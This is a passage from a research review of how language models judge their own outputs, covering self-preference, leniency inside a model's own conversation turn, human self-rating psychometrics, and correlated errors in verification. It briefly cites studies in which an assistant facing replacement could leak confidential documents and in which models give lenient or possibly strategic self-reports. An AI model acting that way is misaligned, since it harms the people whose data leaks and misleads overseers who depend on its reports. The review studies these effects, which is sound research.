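Every judge improved, and Mahbub and Feng attribute this mainly to weaker recognition. The figures support that only modestly. Mistral Small improved most, although it already rarely recognised its own answers and its recognition hardly changed. A smaller programming test raises the same doubt. Another model restyled Llama 3.3 70B's faulty programs without changing their output on the test cases, and Llama compared them with correct programs from GPT-3.5. Llama's accuracy rose from 23% to 55% while its recognition stayed at about 14%, but the comparison involved only about 22 programs.

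Familiarity could explain these gains just as well, because replacing a word with a synonym usually makes a text less probable for the model that wrote it. Mahbub and Feng found that a swap changed a judge's preferences much more when the judge was comparing its own answer with another model's than when comparing two other models' answers. But they chose the method because small edits affect perplexity more in a model's own text, so both explanations predict this result.

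A more thorough disguise had the opposite effect. When judges rewrote a rival's answer in their own words, so that both answers had the judge's style, they favoured their own wrong answers more often and also became better at identifying them. This suggests that style isn't the only cause, since the preference should otherwise have disappeared. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer separates the answers, a judge chooses the one it agrees with.

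A judge can agree with its own answer without recognising it. If it misread the story and chose B, it will tend to vote for B however the answer is worded and whoever wrote it, and disguising the text cannot remove that vote without changing the answer itself. Such votes are shared errors, not self-preference, but an experiment that only counts votes for the judge's own wrong answers will include them. Removing the effect completely would leave a judge of little use because, as Mahbub and Feng acknowledge, it would mean separating the judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct.

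The rewriting may also have weakened the rival answers, since a judge might write a less convincing argument for a conclusion it rejects. The human ratings don't test this, because the raters compared synonym swaps, not these paraphrases.

Agreement probably does not explain the whole preference either. Mahbub and Feng also swapped the reasons, attaching the judge's own prose to the option it had rejected. The three larger judges became more likely to choose that option, which was the right one, while the two smaller judges became less accurate. Style may have swayed the larger judges, or they may have written better reasons than their rivals. In Roytburg and colleagues' stricter swap, some larger models still favoured their own text over another that gave the same wrong answer, which also suggests that wording or reasoning matters.

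### The judge's own turn in a conversation

In the experiments so far, the judge reads finished texts in a new prompt. Khullar and colleagues, who found that models are often more lenient inside the conversation that produced an output, compared three formats. The output appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, in the model's own previous turn, or in the same turn as the score. Their main tests covered four kinds of task:

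- Code correctness: patches for software issues from a benchmark called SWE-bench, with unit tests as the reference label. One comparison between models used 250 cases.
- Code risk: patches for similar issues, where planted comments had led the model to write insecure code.
- Computer use: 200 prepared scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
- Email: simulations in which an assistant facing replacement could leak confidential documents.

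They also used 1,200 MMLU exam questions, 1,000 unanswerable multiple-choice questions and 600 ethics questions.

GPT-5 separated its working code patches from its failing ones with an AUC of 0.99 when it judged them in a new conversation. Its AUC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and scored the patch in one turn. Scores rose most for failing patches, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not fix the judge. Claude Sonnet 4's AUC stayed at 0.99 when it judged GPT-5's patches in the same two formats. In one of the security tests, the patch's placement in the conversation made a judge five times as likely to approve an insecure patch.

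Familiar wording and agreement can't easily explain this, because the judge scores the same kind of output in every format and only the placement differs. Khullar and colleagues suggest that an earlier turn acts as a commitment, and that training models to behave as coherent agents may encourage them to stay consistent with it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can compare text in their own turn with the activations that preceded it. This check could explain why the leniency is usually greatest towards outputs the model actually generated.

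But in the 200 computer-use scenarios, judges also became more lenient towards actions they had not produced, so generating the output isn't always necessary for the bias. Placing text in the judge's turn doesn't always make the judge more lenient. When Khullar and colleagues presented prepared essays on ethical dilemmas as the judge's own, seven of the ten models rated them as more harmful. More reasoning before the score made no consistent difference to the bias on code risk.

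Placement therefore looks like an additional source of bias, but it can't account for the self-preference in ordinary comparisons, where both texts appear together in a new prompt.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues also named a patch's author in the prompt without moving the patch into the judge's own turn. Telling a judge that it had written the patch did not by itself produce the leniency. Average scores for the same insecure patches usually stayed within 0.5 points of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the judge, another model or nobody as the author.

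Chae and colleagues appear to contradict this. Each of their ten judges rated 40 pairs of story selections. Each pair had one selection from the judge and one from another model, and the judge had earlier scored the two about equally. The prompt attributed each selection either to the judge or to "another language model", sometimes falsely. Across 4,800 ratings, selections attributed to the judge scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those attributed to another model. The real author made no significant difference to the score.

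Most of that gap came from marking down work attributed to others. Averaged over the ten judges, labelling work as the judge's own raised scores by about 0.15 points compared with no label, while attributing it to others lowered them by about 0.28. Six judges showed both effects. The only reliable change for Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was scoring work labelled as their own higher, and for GPT-5.5 it was scoring work attributed to others lower.

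The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. On a scale from 0 to 10, the rise of 0.15 points is about 0.25, well within the variation that Khullar and colleagues treated as small, and even the full gap of 0.43 is only about 0.7. The tasks probably matter as well, since whether a patch creates a security risk is a fairly definite question, while the originality of a story selection is largely a matter of taste. Chae and colleagues also paired selections that the judge had scored alike, which made it easier for a label to change the result.

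An earlier label experiment by Panickssery and colleagues is consistent with this. When they swapped the labels on pairs of one-sentence XSum summaries, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.32. On the longer CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where its preference was stronger, it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Llama 2's preferences barely changed on either dataset. The labels named the source models, so GPT-4 may have been responding partly to their reputations.

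A self-label can raise a judge's scores on one criterion while lowering them on another. Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. Compared with the other label, the self-label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

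## What research on human self-ratings shows

Psychologists have compared people's ratings of themselves with outside evidence for decades, and their methods apply to any judge that scores its own work. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, separates two faults that the word "bias" tends to blur. Leniency is a raised average, where self-ratings are higher than the outside evidence supports. Poor rank-order accuracy means that self-ratings put cases in the wrong order, so their correlation with the outside standard is low. Two made-up raters marking their own four essays show that either fault can occur without the other:

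| Essay | Outside mark | Rater A's self-rating | Rater B's self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| 4 | 70 | 90 | 50 |

Rater A gives every essay 20 points too many, but A's marks have a correlation of 1 with the outside marks. Rater B's average is exactly right, but the correlation is 0. Subtracting 20 points would correct Rater A's marks, while no fixed adjustment would help with Rater B's.

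### How well people rank themselves

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared self-rated ability with outside measures such as test scores, grades and supervisors' ratings. The average correlation was 0.29, ranging from 0.09 for nonverbal skills to 0.63 for language competence. One of the 22, by Mabe and West (1982), also found an average of 0.29, but its individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.25. *How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) found a correlation of 0.33 for intelligence.

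People rated themselves more accurately when asked about a specific skill (an average correlation of 0.28 with performance) than when asked about general ability (0.18). Accuracy was also higher when performance had an objective score (0.30) than when another person judged it (0.22). Ratings made after the task were only slightly more accurate than those made before it (0.29 against 0.27). By contrast, in *HARISSA*, a probe improved greatly once the model had written its answer. But the probe judged one particular answer, while many of the human studies asked about ability more broadly.

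Employees' ratings of themselves agree rather poorly with their supervisors' ratings. Zell and Krizan list a correlation of 0.22 for Harris and Schaubroeck's 1988 meta-analysis. Heidemeier and Moser found the same correlation across 115 samples and 37,752 people in *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (2009).

Supervisors' ratings are also an imperfect standard. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* reports an average reliability of 0.52 between supervisors rating overall performance. If their errors are random, even perfectly accurate self-ratings would correlate at only about √0.52 = 0.72 with one supervisor's ratings. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.22 by 0.72 gives 0.31, close to the 0.34 that Heidemeier and Moser report after their own correction. Random error in supervisors' ratings therefore explains some, but not most, of the disagreement.

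These correlations usually compare people with one another, but a self-judging model has to rank its own outputs. If everyone rated like Rater A but added a different number of points, each person would rank their own essays perfectly, yet the correlation across people could be low. A human correlation of 0.29 therefore doesn't predict how well a model will pick the best of its own answers.

### How much people overrate themselves

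Heidemeier and Moser found that, in Western samples, self-ratings were 0.32 standard deviations higher than supervisors' ratings. They measured this leniency separately from the correlation between the two ratings, which doesn't show whether one is higher on average.

Many traits have no objective score, so researchers often ask people to compare themselves with an average peer. Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues pooled 291 such samples, with more than 950,000 participants, in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (2019). People rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above the average peer. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 78% of people would place themselves above average. The gap was larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51), perhaps because people can more easily define a trait such as kindness in a way that flatters them.

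In seven samples that covered both easy and hard abilities, people placed themselves 1.10 standard deviations above average on the easy ones and 0.52 below average on the hard ones. A better explanation than a wish to feel superior, which does not predict the low ratings on hard abilities, is that people think mostly about their own performance and neglect how easy or hard others find the same task. People also rate randomly chosen strangers above average, which suggests that part of the above-average effect comes from comparing any individual with a vague group.

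Zell and colleagues point out that a strong bias can occur alongside an almost perfect ranking. *Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device* found no leniency in self-ratings made under the conditions that Mabe and West had identified as favourable. The self-ratings also converged with supervisors' ratings, but the study interprets this agreement in light of halo, the tendency of one overall impression to influence ratings of separate qualities. For example, two raters who both think someone is a good worker can agree that the person is punctual without either having checked.

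### Sincere belief and impression management

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus distinguishes two sources of flattering self-ratings: self-deceptive enhancement, in which people believe their inflated descriptions of themselves, and impression management, in which they adjust their answers to please an audience.

Incentives matter most for impression management. Job applicants tend to describe themselves more favourably than people with nothing to gain, and volunteers can raise their scores on a personality questionnaire when researchers tell them to fake a good impression. This leniency can change how applicants rank, but only if some exaggerate more than others. If one applicant deserves 60 and claims 80, while another deserves and claims 70, an employer who relies on their self-ratings will choose the weaker applicant.

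Much of the better-than-average effect appears to be sincere, in that people believe their inflated self-ratings. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which people bet money that they would outrank others on objective tests. In other experiments, paying people for unbiased predictions of their performance did not remove the inflation. An audience may still make the exaggeration worse.

Whether people or their friends are better judges depends on the trait. Simine Vazire found that people judge their own anxiety and similar inner states better than their friends do, while friends are better at judging traits that carry strong praise or blame, such as intelligence. Both do about equally well on visible traits such as talkativeness. The quality of one's own work is closer to intelligence than to anxiety, so in people it is among the things an outside view helps most in judging.

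### When two ratings share a method

Two measurements can agree because of how researchers took them. For example, people who tend to tick "agree" will score high on two unrelated questionnaires, so the two sets of scores will correlate. Psychologists call this common method variance.

Suppose every score is the sum of a trait with a loading (weight) of 0.7, a method effect with a loading of 0.5, and random noise. The traits, the method effect and the scores all have a variance of 1, and the method effect is unrelated to the traits. If ρ is the true correlation between two traits, then measuring both by the same method gives

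observed correlation = 0.7 × 0.7 × ρ + 0.5 × 0.5

With ρ = 0.3 the result is 0.49 × 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.40. With ρ = 0 it is still 0.25, so two unrelated traits would appear correlated.

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect this, the multitrait-multimethod design. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. With the same loadings, ρ = 0.3 and method effects that are unrelated to each other, the pattern is:

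| Pair of scores | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.49 × 0.3 + 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.49 × 0.3 | 0.15 |

Scores for the same trait should agree across methods, and more closely than scores for different traits do. These scores narrowly meet that standard. If the method loading rose from 0.5 to 0.6, two different traits measured by one method would correlate at 0.51, which is higher than the correlation for one trait measured by two methods.

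The design works only if the methods really differ. If the two methods in the first row had the same method effect, the correlation would rise from 0.49 to 0.74 without either score becoming more accurate. Researchers disagree about how different two kinds of rater are. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* argues that raters in the same position share a bias, contrary to earlier work which found that two peers agree no more closely than a boss and a peer.

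### Models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models standard human questionnaires on personality and self-control, then compared the answers with the models' behaviour on tasks measuring, for example, risk-taking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between a self-rated trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that human research predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had almost no effect on its sycophancy.

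Questionnaires written for humans may miss the ways models differ. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about behaviours such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five scales, each with an internal reliability of at least 0.93. People then rated samples of the models' ordinary replies on the same five qualities.

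The average correlation between the models' questionnaire answers and the human ratings was 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but that figure is uncertain with only 25 models. The human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, which covers caution and refusals, but the correlation there was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6's answers rated it far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The models' answers were consistent but mostly poor evidence of their behaviour.

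*Strangers to Themselves* is closer to self-judging because it tests each model across many situations instead of comparing models with one another. It compares models' predictions of their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, with measured rates. When models predicted from a description of the situation, the average correlation with behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they could read the exact test questions, but was 0.28 when they were asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general".

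The models were also lenient in their self-reports. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a capability test, where a high rate is flattering, naming the model raised the prediction instead.

However, models sometimes describe themselves less favourably than they behave. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average difference of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire answers and behaviour. The largest difference was for acting rashly under strong emotion, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with lower scores in behavioural tests of the same model.

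Despite these findings, a model's verdict on a finished answer can still have some value. Questionnaires ask about general tendencies, and human self-ratings are also less accurate for general abilities than for specific ones. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that models may have a similar weakness because the computation that produces an answer can contain information about that answer, but a rate across many situations may not be present in any single computation. Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence ranked its trivia answers moderately well, with an AUC of 0.74. The questionnaire studies are therefore stronger evidence against trusting a model's general claim that it judges fairly than against trusting its verdict on a particular answer.

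### Which parts of the comparison apply to models

Leniency and rank-order accuracy can be measured for any judge that gives scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Reporting only correlations with the human marks would have hidden this 219-point difference, because the two models' correlations were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53.

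Eleven of the 12 models rated students' essays more harshly than the human reference, so language models are not generally lenient. But a model that rates other people's writing harshly may still rate its own less harshly.

Models also show a similar halo effect. Sunkavalli found that a model's scores for separate skills were still correlated after accounting for overall essay quality and the judge's severity. Scoring each skill in a separate call roughly halved the median correlation among six cheaper models, from 0.31 to 0.16. On two sets of essays with comparable human ratings, however, none of the models showed more halo than the more affected of the two trained human raters.

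The most important parallel for self-judging is probably shared method. Contreras had three language models rate the same replies that people rated, and never let a model rate a reply from its own developer's models. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, the rated models' questionnaire answers correlated at 0.53 with the language-model ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The correlation with the language-model ratings remained after adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Language models may therefore share an idea of what a responsive assistant is, which may affect both how they describe themselves and how they judge others.

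That explanation is tentative. Human ratings and the language-model judges' ratings correlated at 0.59. If a single common factor explained all three measures, questionnaires and human ratings should correlate at no less than 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The observed correlation of 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the difference could be due to chance.

An applicant may exaggerate to get a job. Training can create a similar incentive without any intention to deceive, because it favours high-scoring outputs whether or not anything in the model represents the aim of impressing the judge. The statistical problem is the same in both cases, since the score influences what people or models produce and so becomes worse evidence of quality.

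Zell and colleagues found that people with higher self-esteem show a stronger better-than-average effect, with a correlation of 0.34. They also cite an experiment in which criticising people's intelligence increased the effect. A model's high score for its own text does not imply a similar motive, since familiar wording or a shared misunderstanding could produce the same score. Similarly, people can underrate their own ability at a hard task because they neglect the difficulties others have with it. Contreras suggests that training may teach models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match.

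Paulhus's distinction between self-deceptive enhancement and impression management is useful for models if it refers only to where the error arises. If a model wrongly calculates 197 and its internal signal also marks the answer as correct, the error resembles self-deceptive enhancement, and reading that signal with a probe won't help. If the internal signal is right but the written verdict is wrong, the error is more like impression management, and a probe could help. The small Qwen3 model that answered "Yes" to every logic question made this second kind of error, though probably not because it was trying to please.

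*Strangers to Themselves* tested whether models were withholding admissions. In one test, a model reported only how many statements in a list applied to it. Researchers use this method to let people admit something embarrassing without identifying it. With models, it recovered no extra information where direct questions had failed. Yet on one set of harmful behaviours, questions about any named model produced constant denial, while questions about AI agents in general produced more informative answers. According to the paper, its tests cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

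### What a psychometrician would require

A psychometrician would ask what a self-judging model's score is meant to measure, and what decision depends on it, before trusting the model. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) argues that choosing a judge requires separate evidence about the validity of its outputs, its behaviour on cloned inputs and its usefulness for the target task. In the paper's main study, the judges passed every clone test but did not meet either strict standard for usefulness.

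The score would then need comparison with a reference that doesn't share the judge's errors. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) describes the problem with two equations:

judge's score = t + c + e

reference score = t + λc + u

Here t is true quality, c is an error that several judges share, e and u are separate errors, and λ is how much of the shared error also affects the reference. If the errors are independent of true quality and of one another, the covariance of the two scores is var(t) + λ·var(c). The covariance can be high because both scores track quality or because both contain the same error, and one judge and one reference are not enough to tell which. More judges and references can help, especially if one reference is known to be free of the shared error.

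A multitrait-multimethod test would therefore score several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, by several methods. For a self-judging model, the methods might be a written verdict, a probe, an unrelated model and human raters. Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of confidence signals covers part of this design because it varied the method, but it measured only one quality. ProbeRM's damage test covers another part by checking whether damaging one quality mainly lowers the matching score. A full test would show whether the accuracy score agrees more with other measures of accuracy than with the same model's clarity score.

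To measure severity, every judge should score the same outputs. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a standard psychometric model for this, the many-facet Rasch model, on ratings of 1,600 news summaries by people and 17 language models. In its usual form, the model is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − severity − difficulty − thresholdₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a judge gives a summary the score k. The difficulty term accounts for high scores being rarer on some qualities than on others, and the threshold accounts for how hard it is to move from one score to the next. The formula assumes that a judge is equally severe on every output. A judge that was lenient only towards its own mistakes would violate that assumption, so a study of self-judging would also need a comparison like Pombal and colleagues' ratio.

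High reliability would not be enough. In Sunkavalli's study, most of the models gave consistent scores from a single call. Averaging repeated calls made the scores more stable, but not much closer to the human marks. Calibrating on human-marked essays helped more. One of the harshest models put 57% of all essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600 before calibration, and still put 26% there after an adjustment based on 100 human-marked essays. The adjustment added a fixed number of points, which corrected the model's average severity but not its disagreements with human markers about particular essays.

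A psychometrician would also want to repeat these checks whenever the judge changes. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points, which a school could easily have mistaken for a decline in its students' writing. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions usually detected four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. When a model judges itself during training, any update to its weights could be such a change.

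Finally, the stakes matter. A questionnaire that works in an anonymous survey may fail when applicants are competing for a job, so psychometricians prefer evidence from the setting where people will use the scores. For a self-judging model, that means checking the outputs that its scores select or reward, as well as an ordinary sample.

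## How shared errors weaken selection

A judge that treats every source alike can still accept its generator's mistakes because it makes the same ones. The simplest example is a judge that works out its own answer and accepts any answer that matches. Such a judge cannot favour an author, but if it calculates 14 × 14 as 197, it will accept 197 from anyone. A generator that makes the same error is the most likely to write 197. Any self-preference that remains after the controls described earlier would add to this problem.

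### What a filter lets through

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, and a system keeps only the answers a judge accepts. Two judges each accept 90% of the right answers. One is related to the generator and often makes the same mistakes, so it accepts 60% of the wrong answers. The other is unrelated and accepts 30% of the wrong answers.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
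|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 630 | 180 | 78% |
| Unrelated | 630 | 90 | 87.5% |

If p is the generator's accuracy, T the share of right answers that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong ones, then

share right = pT / [pT + (1 − p)F]

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) defines verifier gain as this share minus the generator's accuracy. The gain is about 8 points for the related judge and 17.5 for the unrelated one. The related judge need not have any self-preference, since it might accept the same 180 wrong answers if another model had written them.

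More attempts don't remove the difference. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that draws N answers to one question and returns a random one of those the judge accepts. If q = pT + (1 − p)F is the chance that the judge accepts an answer, then

chance of returning a right answer = (pT / q) × [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]

With three attempts, the related judge reaches 77% and the unrelated one 86%. More attempts cannot raise these figures above 78% and 87.5%, respectively.

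These limits assume that the generator has the same 70% chance of being right on every question. At the other extreme, it might always get 70% of the questions right and always get the rest wrong. Retrying until the judge accepts an answer would then give 70% accuracy with either judge, because the generator never produces a right answer to the hard questions. The filter would still reach 78% or 87.5%, but only by leaving some questions unanswered. Verifier gain can therefore overstate the improvement from repeated attempts, although Lu and colleagues found that it predicted fairly well which of 144 generator-judge pairs improved most with up to ten attempts.

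### Best-of-n with an imperfect judge

Best-of-n selection uses a graded score instead of a yes or no. The standard model gives each output a true quality V, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge's score is R = V + E, where the error E is independent of V and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance s². The expected quality of the chosen output then follows in three steps:

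1. The scores have variance 1 + s², so the highest of n scores is on average cₙ√(1 + s²). Here cₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.77 for n = 16.
2. Part of any high score is luck. An output with score R has an expected quality of R / (1 + s²).
3. Putting the highest score into this expression gives an expected quality of cₙ / √(1 + s²).

When s² = 1, the judge's errors vary as much as the quality does. The output it scores highest out of 16 then has an expected quality of 1.25, compared with 0 for an output chosen at random and 1.77 for one chosen by a perfect judge.

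Averaging several judges helps only as far as their errors differ. If k judges have errors of variance s² and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

s² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

| Judges | Variance of the error | Expected quality of the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Four, independent errors | 0.25 | 1.58 |
| Four, errors correlated at 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
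| Any number, errors correlated at 0.8 | at least 0.80 | at most 1.32 |

Four judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent judges. This follows from the formula k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 4 / 3.4, where k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. Prompting one model four times is probably closer to this case than to using four independent judges.

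### Where real judges break the assumptions

The model assumes that errors are independent of quality, which is doubtful when generator and judge are related. If the generator's worst outputs come from a false belief that the judge also holds, the judge overrates exactly those outputs, so E is high where V is low. With a correlation of r between V and E, the expected quality becomes

cₙ(1 + rs) / √(1 + s² + 2rs)

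With s = 1, changing r from 0 to −0.5 lowers the expected quality of the best-of-16 pick from 1.25 to 0.88. The judge's errors are no larger than before, but they now tend to raise the scores of worse outputs and lower the scores of better ones.

The assumption that a model's attempts are independent also often fails. Llama-3-8B solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard and the attempts independent, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar calculates that the real figure is 61%. It is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

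The bell curves also matter because under them cₙ keeps growing with n, so more samples always help, unlike in Wahi's worked example. Iyengar shows that with many samples, the result depends on how often the very highest scores belong to right answers. Weaver, a score that combines many judges and reward models, picked right answers to 86–93% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500, but only about 43% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Taking any answer that a single judge had accepted did better on GPQA, at 46–49%.

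Iyengar also measured the effect of mistakes that judges share. Llama-3.1-70B had written 11,015 wrong answers to the MATH-500 problems, and a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, which left the system's accuracy almost unchanged. On GPQA, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers than a single judge did, and accuracy with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points. A majority vote amplifies whatever most of the judges believe, including their shared mistakes, so it corrects only the mistakes that a minority of them make.

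### Do related models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on multiple-choice exam questions, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 open models on a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. The random baseline is easy to exceed because some wrong options attract almost everyone, but the differences between pairs of models are still informative. In the larger group, models from the same company agreed 6.6 points more often and models with the same architecture 7.6 points more often, after adjusting for accuracy and other features.

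Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, as with the judge without favouritism described at the start of this section. This judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, a weaker model is right on 50 of those 80, and both are wrong on the other 20. If they choose the same wrong option on 12 of those 20, the judge marks these answers correct and the weaker model scores 62 instead of 50. A stronger model loses marks because the judge rejects its right answers to questions the judge got wrong.

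Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read and graded written answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. Their measure, CAPA, therefore has the form

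similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Nine judges without an answer key marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard exam questions. The similarity scores and the models' accuracy came from multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

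Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that reflects ability, since capable models resemble capable judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and tended to be weaker for the largest judges. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had been more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%. The adjustment is imperfect because a model's multiple-choice accuracy can differ from the accuracy of its written answers. Goel and colleagues also say that they have established only a correlation. Showing that similarity causes higher marks would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

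In a follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often pairs among 18 models failed together beyond what question difficulty predicted, giving extra weight to failures on easy questions. They estimated this on biology and psychology questions, then had three of the models judge answers about law and business. Judges tended to be less reliable about models whose failures they shared, with a rank correlation of 0.51 on these answers and 0.44 on MATH-500.

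That evidence is weaker than it looks. Without the extra weight on easy questions, the two correlations fall to 0.29 and 0.03. In addition, reliability is measured as the share of accepted answers that are right, which by the filter formula depends on the generator's accuracy as well as on the judge. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones scores 87.5% when the generator is right 70% of the time, but only 75% when it is right half the time. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect weak generators rather than shared failures.

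### Preference leakage

A judge can also share preferences with a generator that it never trained or encountered. Shared preferences could explain the 23.6% preference leakage that Li and colleagues measured when GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each judged a student model trained on the judge's own text.

Favouritism seems to depend heavily on what the student learns from the generator. The 23.6% effect came from training the student to imitate the generator's answers. When the student instead learned from the generator's choices of the better of two existing responses, the effect was 5.2%. Showing the student four of the generator's answers in the prompt, without training, produced no favouritism (−2.7%). The effect also grew with the share of the generator's text in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared.

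When asked to identify their student's answer in a pair, the judges were right only 30% to 52% of the time, so they were not recognising their students. A small classifier trained to tell three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the texts did contain traces of their origin. Li and colleagues removed some of these traces by having another model rewrite the answers. For students of GPT and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after changes to style, 9.8% after changes to format and 11.2% after changes to wording.

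Preference leakage was lowest on mathematics questions, where a shared false belief would do the most obvious harm. This suggests that much of it comes from shared taste, and only some of it, at most, from shared mistakes. The leakage score compares two judges without a reference label, so it can't show which judge was closer to the truth. Shared taste still affects selection like any other correlated error, because it raises the ratings of some outputs for reasons unrelated to their quality.

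### Checking one's own answers and checking others'

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of self-checking with outside checking, using 37 open models on nine tasks, including school mathematics, Sudoku and factual exam questions. A judge saw the question and a finished answer in a new prompt, reasoned about it, and marked it correct or incorrect. The answer came from the judge itself, another model in its family, or a model from a different family.

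Verifier gain was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families. More accurate models gained no more from self-checking than less accurate ones. They also accepted more of the wrong answers produced by themselves or by models in the same family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. In a further test with 12 models, Lu and colleagues found that the more similar the judge's own solutions were to the generator's, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, both within and across families.

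However, some of the pairs counted as "different family" were closely related, because the models listed as DeepSeek were Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. If relatedness causes the problem, the comparison probably understates the benefit of using a fully unrelated judge.

The design could also exaggerate that benefit because some models had already checked their answers while writing them. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. A second check by the same model may add little because the first has already removed the mistakes the model could find.

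When a strong model checks itself, the generator is also strong, and its mistakes may be hard for any judge to spot, as with GPT-5's failed programs. In Iyengar's results on code, short test suites, which do not depend on any model's beliefs, passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A high acceptance rate for a strong model's mistakes is therefore not enough to show that the judge is related to the generator. A cleaner experiment would give the same wrong answers to several equally able judges that differ only in how closely they are related to the generator.

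An outside judge may also help by being good at the task itself. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a judge from another model raised accuracy on 1,574 questions about videos to 87.2%, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote among the generator's answers. But the more accurate a judge was on its own, the less it gained from seeing the candidate answers, so a strong judge partly replaces the generator.

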